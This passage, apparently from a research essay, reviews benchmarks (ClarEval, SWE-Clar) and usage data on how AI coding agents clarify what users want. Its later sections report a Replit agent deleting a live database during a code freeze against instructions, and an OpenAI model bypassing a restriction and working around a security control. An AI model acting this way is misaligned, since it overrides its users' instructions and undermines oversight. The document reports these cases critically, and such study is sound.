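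GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing details and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%, while CodeLlama-70B recovered only 39%. Codex and Aider both ran on GPT-5, but Codex recovered 75% and Aider 40%. The software around a model therefore seems to affect how well the model finds out what someone wants, which a test of the model alone would not show.

*ClarEval* also measures how many turns each agent took to recover a detail. GPT5-Coder took 1.5 on average because it tended to put several questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4, often asking about one detail and only then identifying another it needed. This average counts only recovered details, so Aider did almost as well as GPT5-Coder, at 1.6, despite missing most details. To account for missed details, Li, Wu and Chang propose a combined score in which a detail is worth 1 if recovered in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in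 the third and nothing if never recovered. GPT5-Coder scored 0.72 and Aider 0.29.

When GPT-4o wrote code from the instructions with details missing, 9% of its programs were correct, compared with 89% when it had those details. But the researchers supplied the details themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how much an agent's own questions would help.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured that benefit on much larger projects with newer models. Its 100 tasks come from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. Once it decides it has enough information, it must build the software without further help. The agent passes a task only if its software passes every test.

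GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra had also helped to write the tasks and the tests, which may have given it an advantage. For two less capable models, the researchers varied how much the agent could find out:

| Model | Information | Tasks passed | Score on questions about the requirements |
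|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Request and project files only | 6% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same, plus the client's answers | 49% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | All requirements from the start | 75% | 93% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Request and project files only | 5% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | The same, plus the client's answers | 39% | 73% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | All requirements from the start | 71% | 96% |

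Asking questions helped a lot, but the agents stopped asking too early. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 tasks when it had to ask for the requirements and 25 when it was given all of them, so incomplete information accounts for about half of its failures. When the nine models chose to stop, the client had fully stated an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

When the same two models could keep questioning the client while they wrote the code, their pass rates fell to 26% and 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's newer answers. Assistants that act first and wait for corrections risk the same confusion, since a correction helps only if the assistant also revises the work it based on the old assumption.

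### Knowing a wish and acting on it

*SWE-Clar* can also measure what an agent knew separately from what it did. After the conversation with the client, the agent is copied. One copy builds the software and the other answers questions about what the client wants. The copies can't communicate, because a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" could remind the copy building the software of a requirement it had overlooked.

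For requirements that an agent explained correctly, its code passed the relevant tests in 86% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. For requirements that it got wrong or couldn't explain, the code still passed in 34% to 68%. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that the agent had learned the wish. It may have followed a common convention or worked out the right behaviour while writing the code.

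In the opposite case, which made up between 6% and 8% of all requirements, a model explained the requirement correctly but failed to carry it out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly said that badly formed data should produce an error, while a valid but empty history should produce an empty result. But its program converted the bad data into an empty list and reported no error.

With a record of the conversation, a tester can tell several cases apart:

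| Had the person stated the wish? | Can a copy of the system state it? | Does the result fit it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The system never found out |
| Yes | No | No | It misunderstood or forgot what the person said |
| Yes | Yes | No | It failed to act on information it had |
| No | No | Yes | It was lucky or had a good default |

The second case was fairly rare in *SWE-Clar*. Once the client had fully stated a hidden requirement, models answered questions about it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time and incompletely 2% to 15% of the time. A copy's correct answer is still limited evidence, because the question directs the copy's attention to one requirement, which the copy doing the work may not have considered at the right moment.

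Deployed agents have also broken plainly stated instructions, where no clarifying question was needed. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The customer, Jason Lemkin, had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

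When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked". A language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its behaviour, so this reply doesn't establish whether the agent had lost track of the instruction or had it available and acted against it. Replit's remedies would help in both cases because they don't depend on the agent understanding its user better. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and make it easier to restore lost data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* adds that Replit also planned to make code freezes binding.

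Another case is more complicated because the model had two conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that was attempting a public benchmark. Its users had told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, bypassing a restriction that should have stopped it.

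The users' instruction was clear, and the benchmark's page had no authority to override it. The model may have weighed the two sources incorrectly or forgotten the instruction. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them behaving as intended for longer. But forgetting can't explain every case. In another incident, the model told the user that it was working around a security control.

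Earlier models had given up on the public submission when they ran into the restriction. They may have made the same mistake about whose instruction to follow, but they would have passed a test that checked only the outcome. OpenAI has since built new tests from the failures it observed and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the work.

### What simulated users can establish

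With a simulated user, a tester knows the hidden wish exactly and can test every system on it under the same conditions. Failures are often informative because a simulated user, with settled wishes and patient answers, is easier to learn from than many people. If an agent repeats a question that this user has just answered, the agent is almost certainly at fault.

The simulator can also make mistakes. Dutta and colleagues compared an ordinary language model told to play the user with their own simulator, which can reveal only the listed wishes. As the assistant, GPT-5.4 averaged 63% accuracy when GPT-5 ran the ordinary simulator and 45% when Phi-4, a smaller model, ran it. With the restricted simulator, it averaged about 62% whichever model was used. Part of an assistant's apparent skill can therefore come from the simulator. The ordinary simulator also invented facts or irrelevant demands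 in 11% of conversations when run on Phi-4.

*SWE-Clar* guards against such errors by having a second model check the client's replies before the agent sees them. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. About 300 of these were wrong in the first draft, and about 60 were still wrong, or had become wrong, after revision. An agent that acted on one of those 60 replies would lose points for the client's mistake.

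Even an accurate simulator rewards agents for fitting its rules. In *ClarEval*, a question such as "Can you provide more details?" matches no keyword and gets no useful answer, though a real person might reply with what the agent needs. Li, Wu and Chang checked their keyword rules against GPT-4o's judgment of 200 questions and found 96.5% agreement. But they had told GPT-4o to count vague questions as failures too, so the check can't show whether a person would have answered them.

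Comparisons have found substantial differences between simulated users and real people. Dutta and colleagues cite Dou and colleagues (2025) and Seshadri and colleagues (2026) as finding that language models playing users are hard to control and tend to invent things and reveal too much. The title of Seshadri and colleagues' paper calls them "unreliable proxies for human users". The training by M R and colleagues helped much less with real people than with simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that people would accept many answers that the simulated user had rejected.

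Real people also miss errors that a simulated user always corrects. Without guidance, about 68% of GPT-5.4's conversations on general knowledge contained an error, usually a wrong assumption. If real users missed half of those, roughly a third of conversations would end with an answer to a question the user hadn't meant. The guess of half is close to the rate at which people accepted faulty answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

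A simulated user also has its full list of wishes from the start, while a person may think of some only later. *SWE-Clar* offers indirect evidence of this from the real conversations behind its tasks. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from a client's first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time. The rest came later, some perhaps because the client had only just thought of them, and an agent couldn't have learned those by asking better questions at the start.

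For these reasons, simulated users are most useful for comparing systems under fixed conditions and for finding which step fails. They can't show how often an assistant will misunderstand its real users or how much its questions will annoy them. Dutta and colleagues accept this limit and describe their simulator as a way to control what the model learns, not as an imitation of real users.

### What happens in ordinary use

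Records of real use have the opposite weakness, because they involve real people but don't list what those people wanted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but its questions increased faster. Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

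In the benchmarks, by contrast, models without guidance mostly answered at once. The difference may arise because Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and because Claude Code has features, such as a planning mode, that may prompt more questions. A wrong guess in a long programming task also wastes more work than a wrong guess about a film. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

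Many of the stops had little to do with learning a wish. The agent needed test results in 21% of them, access to a system in 12% and approval for an action in 11%. In another 35%, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. When people interrupted the agent, they supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and changed their requirements in 5%. Claude sorted the reasons, and Anthropic couldn't check the conversations by hand because of its privacy rules.

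Counting interruptions as wrong assumptions would therefore be a mistake. The interruption rate also depends on how people supervise the agent. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. But experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every action and started stepping in when they saw a problem. An agent could thus be interrupted more often without getting worse at understanding people.

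A low rate of interruptions can be just as misleading, because people interrupt only when they notice something wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled in the same period, which suggests that the agent had improved rather than that people had stopped paying attention. However, Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

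Developers could recover some of the missing information by asking a sample of users, a few days after a task, whether anything in the result was not what they wanted. The delay would give people time to find errors they missed when they accepted the work. Some errors would still go unreported, since Ana, for example, may not look for her passport picture until her next trip.
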